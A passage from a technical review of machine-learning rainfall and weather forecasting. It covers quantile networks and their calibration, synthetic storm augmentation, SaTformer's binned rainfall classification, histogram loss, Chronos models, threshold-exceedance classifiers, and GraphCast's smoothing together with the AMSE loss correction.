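The 99.9% output had 18 times as many hits as the baseline and about 120 times as many false alarms. It reached 200 mm nearly nine times as often as that much rain fell, and about 91% of those warnings were false. The false alarms barely lower SEDI, because $F$ divides them by the millions of cell-days with less than 200 mm of rain and is only 0.14%. From the 95% output upwards, SEDI rises while the CSI falls.

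The top output still detects the conditions that produce extreme rain, since picking the same number of cell-days at random would have caught only about three events. The comparison with the baseline is incomplete in the same way as the one in West Bengal, because both networks had to reach the same fixed threshold. Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting forecasts so that there are as many warnings as events before calculating SEDI. For the baseline, that would mean 2,111 warnings instead of about 220, but the paper does not report this test.

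In Texas, the same calculation gives about 180,000 false alarms for the top output, or 20 for every hit. The 95% output caught 4,143 events with about 13,000 false alarms, and its CSI was 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the top output. California has the highest SEDI, 0.998, but also the most false alarms per hit. The estimate there is between 275,000 and 720,000 false alarms for 534 hits, a wide range because rounding matters more when SEDI is so close to 1. The median output had the best CSI in California, at about 0.13.

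At 300 mm, the top output detected all 15 Californian events, and the paper gives a SEDI of 1.000. But the score is undefined under Ferro and Stephenson's definition when there are no misses, because the formula then contains the logarithm of zero.

The event counts also overstate the evidence, because one hurricane can bring 200 mm of rain to thousands of cells in a day. The Texas test set works out to about five years. If those years came directly after the training data, they include Hurricane Harvey in August 2017, which could account for most of the 10,720 events. For Florida, Najafi and colleagues trained five versions with different random seeds. The top output caught 75.8% of events on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. This small spread shows that training is stable, but all five versions were tested on the same few storms.

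### Is the top output a 99.9% quantile?

Rain should exceed a calibrated 99.9% quantile on at most 0.1% of cell-days. The rate can be lower because the quantile is zero where rain is very unlikely. The paper gives the measured rates for versions trained with some synthetic data.

| Output | Highest rate for a calibrated quantile | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 4.93% | 2.02% |
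| 99% | 1% | 1.76% | 0.73% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.43% | 0.16% |

Florida's top output is therefore too low, despite all its false alarms. A properly calibrated output would be higher and would give even more false alarms. Najafi and colleagues also report that on days with more than 1 mm of rain, rainfall exceeded the top output about 15 times too often. That figure exaggerates the problem because the wet days were selected after the fact. Rain falls on about a third of Florida's cell-days, so on those days it would exceed even a perfect 99.9% quantile about three times too often.

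The training loss is part of the problem because it does not target the stated quantiles. For the three upper outputs, it weights cases above a moderate rain threshold six times as heavily as the rest, and a weight that depends on the outcome shifts a quantile just as it shifts a mean. Suppose a cell has a one-in-four chance of passing the threshold. The best value for the 99.9% output is then one that rain exceeds with probability 0.0375%, well below the intended 0.1%. Najafi and colleagues left the median unweighted for this reason. The weighting therefore pushes the upper outputs too high, yet the 99.9% output for Florida is still too low. The good match at the 95% level in Florida may be the result of two errors cancelling.

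Scarce data could explain the shortfall. In 12,400 days, rain in any one cell passes its overall 99.9% quantile only about 12 times, and the extremes in neighbouring cells mostly come from the same storms. In *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, Brettin and Zanna (2026) trained a quantile network on satellite rainfall only up to the 95% quantile.

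Najafi and colleagues instead blame the coarse inputs for the top output's poor result at 300 mm in Florida, where it detected 19 of 75 events. When they tried a larger output layer, it detected none. But the Texas network detected 1,441 of 2,265 such events with equally coarse inputs, so 25 km cells don't always prevent detection.

The paper's comparisons support using pinball loss. When the team took quantiles from the spread of five single-output networks, rain in Florida exceeded the estimated 99.9% level on 25% of cell-days, rather than the expected 0.1%. Networks trained towards the same target mostly make similar predictions, so the spread of those predictions is a poor measure of how much the rain can vary. The special output layer mattered less for detection. A simpler quantile network with one shared output layer, whose outputs were sorted afterwards, detected 79.5% of events at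 200 mm, compared with 73.8% for Q-SRDRN with the same synthetic data.

### Adding synthetic storms

A common way to help models predict rare events is to add artificial examples to the training data. Najafi and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that uses random numbers to generate different rain maps from the same coarse weather data. For Florida, they kept 83 generated maps, each at least 3% more intense than the real one.

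They call this remedy "fruitless" for a single-output network because, they argue, weighted absolute error averages real and synthetic labels at the same input. But this loss targets a weighted median, as they correctly say elsewhere in the paper, and a median does not average the labels. They describe one failed trial as having averaged targets of 3.7 mm and 178 mm. With one of each at the same input, squared error would give about 91 mm, but their loss gives 178 mm because that label has over six times the weight. With seven labels of 3.7 mm for every one of 178 mm, their loss gives 3.7 mm. A real network may predict a value in between, but this would be because it can't change its output sharply between similar inputs, not because the loss targets an average.

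Data augmentation did help the baseline slightly, but in only one of 23 trials. Adding 83 maps lowered its RMSE from 9.16 to 8.97 mm and raised its hits from 88 to 95, while adding more maps made it worse. Q-SRDRN also got worse with 186 added maps, so changing the loss did not remove the problem. *Deep Learning for Daily Precipitation and Temperature Downscaling* (2021), the original SRDRN paper, says in its abstract that data augmentation contributed to that single-output network's success. Its task was easier, though, because the coarse rain was an averaged copy of the fine rain.

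The 83 maps greatly improved Q-SRDRN's median output. Its hits at 200 mm in Florida rose from 14 to 1,038, and its SEDI of 0.866 implies only about 1,160 false alarms, so it gave about as many warnings as there were events. Its CSI was about 0.32, better than any output in the Florida table, and its RMSE fell from 8.80 to 8.67 mm. This is arguably a stronger result than the headline figure of 1,598 hits. The top output barely changed, with 1,558 hits.

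It is unclear why this worked. Najafi and colleagues estimate that the maps shift the median by less than 0.6%, and a shift that small can hardly explain a 74-fold rise in hits if it is the same everywhere. But the maps are all wetter versions of real days, so they could raise the median substantially in a few kinds of storm, and a moderate rise during one hurricane could push hundreds of cells past 200 mm at once. Counting the hits in each storm would show whether this happened.

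In California the synthetic maps lowered the median's SEDI from 0.833 to 0.739. The team had retrained the generator on Californian data but kept the design and input variables they had tuned for Florida. They suggest that the maps blurred a median that was already good because California's extreme rain comes from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that show up clearly even in coarse data. But they also added 385 maps, about 3.1% of the training data, when 1.5% had already done harm in Florida. The test can't separate the effect of the region from that of the amount of synthetic data. The team also states in the abstract that the method does not transfer to Texas, but they never trained the Texas network with synthetic maps.

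### What a flood planner could do with it

A planner with decades of coarse climate simulations could use the top output to choose which days to run through a computationally intensive flood model. In Florida, it picked out 0.16% of cell-days, which contained 76% of the events. The gap between outputs also shows how far the rain could exceed the median. Najafi and colleagues give the example of two places with a median of 10 mm, where the top output is 20 mm in one and 220 mm in the other.

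To issue public warnings, a planner would need to use forecast weather as input, which has its own errors. In Florida, about one in eleven of the top output's alarms was correct, which may justify checking pumps but probably not an evacuation. The 95% output would be a better starting point for warnings in Florida and Texas.

The 99.9% output also can't replace the figures engineers use to size drains. It estimates the rainfall exceeded on one day in 1,000 among days with the same coarse weather, whereas a 100-year storm has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year, or roughly one day in 36,500. Estimates of the 100-year storm are already sensitive to single events. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, note that including Harvey raised the 24-hour figure around Houston by more than 3 inches (76 mm).

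Drainage design also depends on how rain moves and builds up over hours, which daily quantiles for separate cells don't describe, so Tsao and colleagues generate whole storms. In two Houston catchments, 12 historical storms covered 60% of the withheld flood responses, and adding the generated storms raised this to 76%. They treat the generated storms as scenarios rather than extra years of record, because a generator can show what a severe storm might look like but not how often one occurs.

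## Rain from satellite images: predicting categories instead of amounts

Quantile networks fix a set of probabilities and learn the rainfall amount for each. A network can instead divide the range of possible rainfall into fixed intervals, called bins, and learn a probability for each. Predicting an amount then becomes classification, the task of assigning cases to categories. *A Space-Time Transformer for Precipitation Forecasting* (Harris and Chen, 2025) takes this approach with SaTformer, which won the cumulative-rainfall task of the 2025 Weather4Cast, an annual forecasting competition.

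Entrants received one hour of satellite images, made up of four frames in 11 visible and infrared bands. They had to forecast the rain that radar would measure over the next four hours, averaged over a 64 km square. SaTformer cuts the frames into 256 small patches, and a transformer compares every patch with every other across space and time. Its final layer outputs a probability for each of 64 rainfall categories instead of one amount.

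### From an amount to a set of bins

The bins are evenly spaced between the smallest and largest amounts in the training data, and each amount goes into the bin with the nearest centre. If the centres were at 0, 5, 10 mm and so on, 7 mm would count as 5 mm and 8 mm as 10 mm. The training label is 1 for the bin containing the amount and 0 for the other 63.

The final layer produces a score $z_i$ for each bin, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

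$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability the network gave to bin $k$, the bin that contains the observed amount. It is 0.1 if that probability was 90%, 0.9 if it was 40% and 4.6 if it was 1%. If bin $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ among cases with the same inputs, the average loss is $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$, which is lowest when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$. On the flagged days of the earlier example, a perfectly trained network therefore gives 60% to the 0 mm bin, 40% to the 20 mm bin and nothing to the bins between.

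Most of the competition's training cases have little or no rain, and Harris and Chen found that a network trained with plain cross-entropy quickly overfitted to them. They therefore multiplied the loss for each case by $w_i = -\ln f_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of training cases in its bin. The best probabilities then become

$$q_i = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}.$$

In the example, the 90% of days that are dry get a weight of 0.105, and the 10% that are wet get a weight of 2.30, about 22 times as much. The table shows how this weighting affects a perfectly trained network. The last column is the mean of the average CRPS on dry days and the average CRPS on wet days.

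| Loss | Forecast chance of 20 mm, flagged days | Forecast chance of 20 mm, other days | Average forecast (mm) | CRPS, all days | CRPS, dry and wet counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 40% | 2.5% | 2.0 | 1.35 | 5.0 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 94% | 36% | 9.5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The weighted network predicts nearly five times as much rain as actually falls, and its CRPS over all days is worse than the 2.0 from always forecasting no rain. But it still scores best when dry and wet days count equally.

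Harris and Chen tested their weights with this second kind of score, which counts a rare bin as much as a common one. The weights lowered the CRPS from 6.91 to 2.64 and raised the share of cases in which the correct bin was among the three most probable from 7.6% to 27.2%. As the example shows, distorted probabilities alone can produce such an improvement in CRPS. A forecaster could undo the distortion by dividing each probability by its bin's weight and rescaling, but the paper does not describe this step.

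### What won the competition?

The competition used ordinary CRPS, and SaTformer scored 3.135. This version was trained with the weights, so they can't have hurt the score severely, but Harris and Chen give no competition score for a version trained without them. They do give scores for different numbers of bins.

| Bins | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
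| CRPS | 14.18 | 5.99 | 4.29 | 3.90 | 3.14 | 3.61 | 5.31 | 4.78 |

Rounding loses detail when there are few bins. Using many bins leaves few training cases in each, and cross-entropy penalizes probability placed one bin away from the outcome as much as probability placed at the far end of the range. Harris and Chen compared different numbers of bins on the competition data, so SaTformer's score of 3.135 is the best of eight attempts. With 32 or 128 bins, it would have scored worse than the runner-up's 3.37.

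The runner-up used regression instead of classification. Bhuskute, Gopalan and Shah (2025), in *Computationally-efficient deep learning models for nowcasting of precipitation*, trained small recurrent networks with squared error to predict cloud-top temperatures in a single infrared band. Cold cloud tops are a sign of rain, so the team converted each temperature $T$, in kelvins, into a rain rate with a fitted formula, $R = \alpha\,\max(0,\,300-T)^{\beta}$. They then set the forecast probabilities by hand, treating any amount below 2 mm as certain.

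SaTformer's score was only 7% lower, despite its larger network, 11 bands and learned probabilities. This comparison doesn't test squared error on rain, because the loss applied to temperatures, which don't cluster at exactly zero.

The architecture clearly mattered. With the same weighted loss, versions of SaTformer that handled space and time in separate steps had a bin-averaged CRPS of 3.39 or 4.39, compared with 2.64 for the full model. Harris and Chen did not train the same transformer with one output and squared error, so they did not measure how much the bins contribute.

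### Reading a number back out

The competition required only a cumulative distribution, which can be calculated by adding up SaTformer's bin probabilities from the lowest bin. Anyone who needs a single amount has to choose how to derive it from those probabilities. The table compares a flagged day with a day on which 8 mm is certain to fall, assuming the bins are narrow enough to represent both.

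| Read from the bins | Flagged day | Certain 8 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 mm | 8 mm |
| Median | 0 mm | 8 mm |
| Most probable amount | 0 mm | 8 mm |
| 90% quantile | 20 mm | 8 mm |
| Chance of at least 10 mm | 40% | 0% |

A network trained on squared error outputs 8 mm on both days, so its forecast can't show that one of them will be either dry or very wet. A network that predicts a probability for each rainfall bin gives the two days different forecasts. But if each forecast is then reduced to its mean, both days are 8 mm again, which is too low to trigger the flood office's 10 mm alarm.

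The most probable amount is even less useful to the office, because it is zero whenever the chance of rain is below one half. As with the quantile networks, the office benefits only if it chooses a probability threshold for issuing warnings.

### Why bins can improve the average

In practice, a network trained on bins sometimes has a lower MSE than one trained on squared error, although in theory this should give no advantage if the mean of the bins is just the conditional mean. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (Imani, Luedemann and colleagues, 2024) extended a 2018 study by Imani and White that had found such gains. It compared networks that differed only in the output layer and the loss. One version output a single number and used squared error, while the others output probabilities for 100 bins and used the mean as the forecast.

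Their preferred version spreads each training label over neighbouring bins in a narrow bell curve, so predictions in nearby bins get partial credit. They also tested labels that put all the weight in one bin, as SaTformer's do. The table gives the RMSE on new data, averaged over five runs.

| Target | Squared error | One-bin labels | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals | 48.21 | 45.15 | 43.67 |
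| Release year of a song | 8.69 | 8.64 | 8.62 |
| Location of a CT image | 0.267 | 0.660 | 0.274 |
| A telecommunications measure | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.67 |

Smoothed labels lowered the RMSE for bike rentals by 9%, equivalent to an 18% lower MSE. They lowered the error only slightly for songs, and the slight increases on the other two datasets are within the uncertainty of the averages. In forecasts of oil temperature in electricity transformers, smoothed labels gave a lower MSE in 11 of 12 comparisons across three types of model.

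Rounding explains most of the poor CT result for one-bin labels. The bins were 1.25 units wide, so rounding alone causes an average absolute error of about 0.31, almost exactly the 0.309 that the network had on its training data. Smoothing avoids this error because it splits the probability between neighbouring bins according to where in a bin the value lies.

Predicting a distribution may improve results by making the encoder learn better features, as van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggested for Dutch radar. Imani and colleagues tested this on the CT data by freezing an encoder trained with smoothed bins and training a new squared-error output on top of it. The RMSE was 3.55, far worse than the 0.267 of a network trained on squared error throughout. When they instead trained a bin output on a frozen squared-error encoder, the RMSE was 0.287. Adding distribution prediction as a side task to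 a squared-error network didn't help much.

The swap is not an entirely fair comparison, because the bin output has about 100 times as many parameters and can make better use of any features it receives. But it is still evidence against the idea that bin training produces features that are better for every purpose.

Imani and colleagues instead attribute the gains mainly to optimisation, the step-by-step adjustment of the network's parameters during training. Under squared error, the correction from each training example is proportional to the forecast's error, so a rare storm can cause a very large one. Under cross-entropy, the correction to each bin's score is the forecast probability minus the label's probability, which can't exceed 1 in size however heavy the rain. A rare storm is therefore less likely to disrupt what the network has learned from other days.

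Their measurements fit this explanation. With smoothed bins, the corrections varied less during training and the training error fell faster. When they also trained networks to reproduce a sine wave, shifting the whole wave upwards slowed training with squared error but not with bins.

However, faster training can't be the whole explanation. On the bike data, the squared-error network fitted its training cases more closely than the smoothed-bin network (an RMSE of 19.5 against 23.2) but did worse on new cases, so the bins helped there by reducing overfitting. Imani and colleagues cite theory that links smaller corrections to a smaller gap between training and test error, which could connect faster training to reduced overfitting, but they call their optimisation results "still preliminary".

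Part of the gain also comes from the output layer. Keeping the bins but training their mean with squared error achieved about half of the full improvement for bike rentals, lowering the RMSE to 45.8.

They did not test rainfall, where extreme values make it hard to choose bins. They describe the same difficulty in predicting views of online videos, a few of which go viral. Covering the full range with narrow bins requires an enormous output layer, while wide bins lose the differences between ordinary values. If the range is cut off, the model cannot forecast anything above the cutoff.

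### Chronos and the cost of committing

Some forecasting models learn from large collections of time series and then forecast new series without retraining. One of these, Chronos, sorts values into 4,096 bins and is trained with cross-entropy. A later version, Chronos-Bolt, predicts quantiles and is trained with pinball loss. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2026) compares the two because they share a transformer design and have similar sizes and training data.

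In one test, the series switched between 0 and 1. When it followed a regular pattern, Chronos, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM, a model trained on squared error, all continued it. When each value was random, Chronos forecast values close to 0 or 1, while TimesFM moved towards the mean of 0.5. Chronos-Bolt also forecast values between 0 and 1, any of which is a valid median here. Yu and colleagues then made the regular pattern gradually more random and measured how far each forecast was from the nearer of 0 and 1. That distance grew more for TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt than for Chronos.

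A forecast of 0 or 1 has twice the expected squared error of a forecast of the average (0.5 against 0.25), just as it did for the storm placed in a random cell. It also doesn't solve the problem of rare events, because the most probable amount of rain is usually zero. The test covers only single forecasts, and Chronos-Bolt's outer quantiles could still show that both values are likely.

Sharp forecasts are more useful when the shape of a series matters. In an example from a chaotic system, neither Chronos nor Chronos-Bolt stayed close to the true path, but Chronos produced a more believable continuation. Its absolute and squared errors were not much better than Chronos-Bolt's, so those scores largely did not reflect the difference.

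Averaging worked better on a seasonal curve with occasional random spikes, which Yu and colleagues compare to demand for a product. Chronos sometimes predicted spikes, while Chronos-Bolt generally left them out. The past values didn't show when the next spike would come, so a predicted spike would usually receive the double penalty.

Their test with outliers in a sine wave had a more mixed result. Chronos had lower errors when the outliers were few or small, but its errors varied more because it occasionally forecast an outlier. Yu and colleagues attribute Chronos's advantage to the binning of its inputs, which makes an extreme value stand out less. In Chronos-Bolt, a large input produces a large internal signal that can obscure the rest. This sensitivity to large values helped Chronos-Bolt on a series made up mostly of zeros, where the few non-zero stretches carried the useful information.

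These examples are constructed, and the two models differ in more than their losses. Chronos-Bolt also reads values in blocks of 16, which smooths out fast changes. The 0-or-1 test is the clearest evidence about the loss, because its results match what each loss should produce.

### Classifying the event or modelling the whole distribution

A flood office that cares about only one threshold could use two bins and train a network to predict the chance that rainfall will exceed it. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) compares this direct approach with modelling the full distribution. Its models forecast hourly rain at 268 stations in southeastern France, up to six hours ahead, using data from 2016 to 2018. The inputs were recent readings from each station and its ten nearest neighbours, and forecasts from two physics-based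 weather models.

Both approaches used the same network design up to the output. The direct classifier was trained with binary cross-entropy and needed a separate network for every threshold. The other approach used one network. Like the hurdle models described earlier, it output the chance of rain and the two parameters of a lognormal distribution for the amount. The chance of passing any threshold can be calculated from these three outputs.

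The table compares the two at a threshold that rain exceeded in about 4% of hours and at one it exceeded in about 0.4%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen hour with the event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen hour without it, so it measures discrimination. The log score is the average yes/no cross-entropy, and lower is better.

| Event frequency | Hours ahead | AUC, classifier | AUC, distribution | Log score, classifier | Log score, distribution |
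|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.075 | 0.069 |
| 4% | 6 | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.104 | 0.093 |
| 0.4% | 1 | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 0.4% | 6 | 0.872 | 0.941 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

Predicting the full distribution worked slightly better for the more common event and much better for the rare one. Wind forecasts at 278 stations showed the same pattern. For winds that occurred in 0.5% of hours, the AUC one hour ahead was 0.982 with the full distribution and 0.963 with the classifier. These scores combine the test data with the validation data used to decide when to stop training, but Baggio and Muzy report the same ranking on each set separately.

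The classifier's log scores for the rare rain event are poor. Six hours ahead, it did worse than a constant forecast of a 0.4% chance, which would score about 0.026. Its AUC of 0.872 shows that it still ranked the hours usefully. Rescaling its probabilities could therefore have improved the log score somewhat, but not the AUC, because rescaling doesn't change the ranking.

Baggio and Muzy attribute the gap to what each network can learn from moderate rain. With a 10 mm threshold, an hour with 9 mm of rain gets the same "no" label as a dry hour when training the classifier. The distribution network trains on the actual amount, so it can learn that similar conditions shift the whole distribution upwards and make reaching 10 mm more likely.

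They support this with a simplified model in which each outcome is a predictable part plus bell-curve noise of known size. If an event has frequency $p$ in $N$ training cases, the classifier effectively learns from about $pN$ cases and the distribution model from all $N$. The squared error in the distribution model's estimated probabilities is then roughly $p$ times the classifier's, ignoring constants and slowly changing terms. Simulations with 30 separate training sets agreed closely with the formulas.

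The real gap was much smaller than a factor of 0.004 would imply. This is not surprising, because the calculation assumes that the distribution has the right shape and leaves out errors that remain even with unlimited data.

SaTformer falls between these two approaches. It predicts a full distribution, but its loss treats neighbouring bins as unrelated categories, so examples of moderate rain can improve predictions for the extreme bins only through shared features. A lognormal curve links moderate and extreme amounts directly. Treating the bins as unrelated may also explain why SaTformer got worse with more than 64 of them, since each extra division left the rare bins with fewer examples.

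The link is only as accurate as the assumed curve. Baggio and Muzy tried two other distributions for the wet hours and found little difference, although the Weibull did slightly worse. They conclude that predictable shifts of the whole distribution matter more than the exact shape of its upper end. But an event with a frequency of 0.4% occurs about 35 hours a year at each station, and rain exceeded even their highest threshold in about 18 hours a year. The shape of the upper end could matter much more for a storm that comes once in several decades.

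## GraphCast: smooth global forecasts and a change to the loss

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, forecasts global weather up to ten days ahead. It is trained on squared error, which pushes it towards averages and blurs its forecasts. Storms tend to be in about the right place but too weak. Other AI models have the same fault. *Why Deterministic AI Weather Models Fail at Extremes and Physical Conservation* reports that leading AI models followed the track of Storm Ciarán well but put its peak winds 8 to 9 metres per second below those of a physics-based model.

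GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) is a neural network that takes the current state of the weather and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state covers about a million grid points, roughly 28 km apart at the equator, with 227 values at each point for quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its own output as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

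Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017. The loss at first covered one six-hour step, and they gradually extended it to 12 steps, or three days, averaging the squared error over all of them. This improved the forecasts for later days but made them blurrier, because uncertainty about position grows with lead time, as it does for radar. They left rain out of their main evaluation because rain in ERA5 has known biases, so we can learn little from their scores about zero-inflated data.

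### How strong should a forecast be?

A short calculation gives the amount of smoothing that squared error favours. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, use it to explain GraphCast's blur, and it leads to the same scaling rule that Wan and colleagues proved. Suppose the forecast and the outcome have the same mean, standard deviations $s_f$ and $s_y$, and correlation $\rho$. Then

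$$\mathrm{MSE} = s_f^2 + s_y^2 - 2\rho\,s_f s_y = (s_f - \rho\,s_y)^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,s_y^2.$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast's spread. The squared bracket is zero when $s_f/s_y = \rho$, so the MSE is lowest when the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to the outcome's equals the correlation between forecast and outcome. Subich and colleagues assume normal distributions, but the algebra holds for any distribution with a finite variance, including that of rainfall.

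The flagged-days example fits the rule, with a standard deviation of 3 mm for the original predictions, 6 mm for the observations, and a correlation of 0.5. As before, the formula gives 9 + 36 − 18 = 27 for the original predictions and 36 + 36 − 36 = 36 for the stretched ones.

A forecast with the full natural spread has $2/(1+\rho)$ times the MSE of the best-scaled one. Its MSE is 5% higher at a correlation of 0.9, a third higher at 0.5 and double at zero, as with the storm placed in a random cell. Keeping the full spread therefore raises the MSE most where the forecast contains the least information.

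### The same rule for large and small waves

A weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, much as a sound is a sum of tones. Long waves describe broad areas of high and low pressure, and short waves add fronts and the cores of cyclones. The power at each scale is the sum of the squared sizes of all waves of that length, and its square root is the amplitude. Coherence is the correlation between the forecast waves and the real ones at that scale. It is 1 if the two patterns differ only in strength, and near 0 if the positions of the forecast waves are unrelated to those of the real ones.

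The squared error of a whole map equals the sum of the squared errors at each scale, so the rule applies to every scale separately. With forecast power $P_f$, observed power $P_o$ and coherence $C$, the contribution of one scale is

$$\mathrm{MSE}_k = P_f + P_o - 2C\sqrt{P_f P_o},$$

which is lowest when $\sqrt{P_f/P_o} = C$. Short waves are generally harder to predict than long ones, and coherence falls as the forecast extends further ahead. A network trained on squared error therefore keeps the broad pattern and fades the fine detail, more so each day.

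### Fading first, learning later

Subich and colleagues tracked this process while training a coarser GraphCast with 1° cells. They measured temperature waves about 400 km long at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. After a quick adjustment from the random starting output, the amplitude ratio and the coherence stayed close to each other. The network first smoothed these waves, then gradually restored part of their amplitude as it learned to predict them. When the training forecasts were lengthened to three days, the smoothing at longer lead times increased again.

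The formula suggests why fading comes first. Full-strength waves in random places have a squared error of $2P_o$. Fading them to nothing halves the error to $P_o$ and requires no knowledge of the weather. Learning to predict the waves with a coherence of 0.5 is much harder, and then lowers the error only from $P_o$ to $0.75P_o$.

A flat output early in training is therefore a normal stage, like the constant output that Rubruck and colleagues observed before networks started using their inputs. It doesn't show that the inputs lack information or that the network can't use it. Anyone considering stopping a training run should check whether coherence is still rising. If it has levelled off, the network may have reached the limit of what is predictable or may be stuck, and the curve doesn't show which.

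If the amplitude is well below the coherence, the output is weaker than the network's information justifies, and scaling it up would reduce the squared error. If both are close to zero, the output holds almost no usable information at that scale, although earlier layers might. The published curves cover only one variable at one wavelength, so the timing could differ for other variables or wavelengths, especially for rain.

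### Separating strength from position

To stop the fading, Subich and colleagues rewrote the squared error at each scale as two parts:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_k = \left(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_f P_o}\,(1-C).$$

The first part measures error in strength and is zero when the forecast waves are as strong as the real ones. The other part measures error in position, but it is multiplied by the forecast's own amplitude, so a network can reduce it just by making the waves weaker. The adjusted mean squared error (AMSE) removes this option by using the larger of the two powers instead:

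$$\mathrm{AMSE}_k = \left(\sqrt{P_f}-\sqrt{P_o}\right)^2 + 2\max(P_f,P_o)\,(1-C).$$

The table applies both losses to the flagged-days figures, as if they described a single scale with an observed amplitude of 6 and a coherence of 0.5.

| Forecast amplitude | Strength error (both losses) | Position error, MSE | Position error, AMSE | Total MSE | Total AMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 36 | 27 | 45 |
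| 6 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 9 | 9 | 54 | 81 | 63 | 90 |

Squared error is lowest at half strength, while the new loss, AMSE, is lowest at full strength. AMSE has no extra settings to tune and is zero only when the forecast matches the outcome exactly.

AMSE could also affect what a network learns. Under squared error, the benefit of placing waves more accurately is proportional to their forecast amplitude, so it shrinks as the network weakens them, while under AMSE it stays the same. Subich and colleagues suggest that training with AMSE from the start might therefore improve the prediction of fine detail, but that the early smoothing under squared error might make training easier. They used AMSE only to adjust a model that was already trained, because a full test would need far more computation.

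The adjusted model still produces one map for each starting state. If the power at each scale is predictable, the best map under AMSE is the conditional mean with every scale amplified to its natural strength. Forecasts of winter storm Eunice look consistent with this. With the long waves filtered out, the original and adjusted versions showed very similar structures, but the adjusted version's were stronger.

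### Results after 26 GPU-days

The adjustment took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor (GPU), whereas developers of similar models report about a year for training from scratch. Subich and colleagues began with single six-hour steps and worked up to three-day forecasts, then tested the adjusted model on data from 2022.

Effective resolution here means the wavelength at which a forecast has lost 25% of its power. For the original GraphCast, five days ahead, this was about 1,250 km. The adjusted version had no comparable loss, but its long forecasts had too much power at wavelengths below about 160 km, so 160 km was taken as its effective resolution. The improvement from 1,250 to 160 km therefore compares a limit set by too little detail with one set by too much. Neither figure shows that features 200 km across are in the right place. The original GraphCast could also still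 predict some detail at wavelengths below 1,250 km. If its amplitude followed the rule, a 25% loss of power corresponds to a coherence of about 0.87, which is still high.

The original version made tropical cyclones between June and September 2022 too weak, and this error grew the further ahead it forecast. The adjusted version kept them about as strong as in the weather analyses used for training, which themselves underestimate the strength of real cyclones. Both versions had the same errors in storm position. Five days ahead, both forecast Hurricane Ian's position to within about 125 km, but only the original made the storm unrealistically weak.

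Surface wind forecasts also improved. Five days ahead, the original's winds at North American weather stations were too light across the whole range, while the adjusted version's matched the distribution in the analyses. This comparison pools all the winds, so it doesn't test whether strong winds were forecast at the right station on the right day. Temperature extremes were realistic in both versions, probably because surface temperature depends strongly on altitude, which is always among the network's inputs.

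By the rule above, RMSE for single forecasts should get worse. Subich and colleagues report RMSE only for the average of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart, and it hardly changed. Averaging blurs the unpredictable detail again, so this score leaves out most of the expected increase in error. They also calculated the CRPS of each set of nine. The table gives the CRPS for a central lead time of 7.5 days, including for versions that had the same extra training with other losses.

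| Version | Geopotential, 500 hPa (m²/s²) | Temperature, 850 hPa (K) | Humidity, 700 hPa (g/kg) | Wind, 850 hPa (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 162.5 | 1.003 | 0.652 | 1.904 |
| More training, squared error | 155.7 | 0.949 | 0.652 | 1.886 |
| More training, absolute error | 155.4 | 0.947 | 0.624 | 1.859 |
| More training, AMSE | 153.3 | 0.935 | 0.634 | 1.882 |

Geopotential describes the height of a pressure surface, and so the broad pattern of highs and lows. About three-quarters of AMSE's improvement on geopotential came from extra training with squared error. Absolute error gave the best score for humidity and wind, and for eight of the 12 combinations of variable and lead time tested, although its forecasts remained much smoother than AMSE's. Making maps sharper is therefore partly separate from producing a better set of forecasts.

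The change to the loss helped rain least, improving its CRPS slightly at long lead times and worsening it at short ones. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is local and never negative, so waves describe it poorly. The stretched flagged-days predictions, one of which was negative, had the same problem.

### Detail in unknown places

A full-strength forecast no longer gives the average outcome. When the forecast varies as much as the weather does, each extra unit in the forecast corresponds, on average, to only $\rho$ extra units in the actual weather. In the stretched example, a forecast of 14 mm is followed by 8 mm on average. As with the weighted losses, the flood office could get the same alarms from the original forecast by lowering its threshold.

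The problem is greatest for detail that nobody can predict. When coherence is zero whatever the network does, AMSE is still lowest at full power, and every pattern with that power has the same expected loss. To minimize the loss, the network has to place fronts or showers somewhere, and the map doesn't show which features it can predict and which it can't.

Whether this matters depends on the use. Realistic amplitude helps someone estimating how strong a hurricane will become, wherever it lands. It also helps a forecasting system that takes the map as input and needs plausible weather. But a harbour master deciding whether to close one port needs to know the probability of a direct hit, which a single sharp map can't give.

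### Many forecasts instead of one

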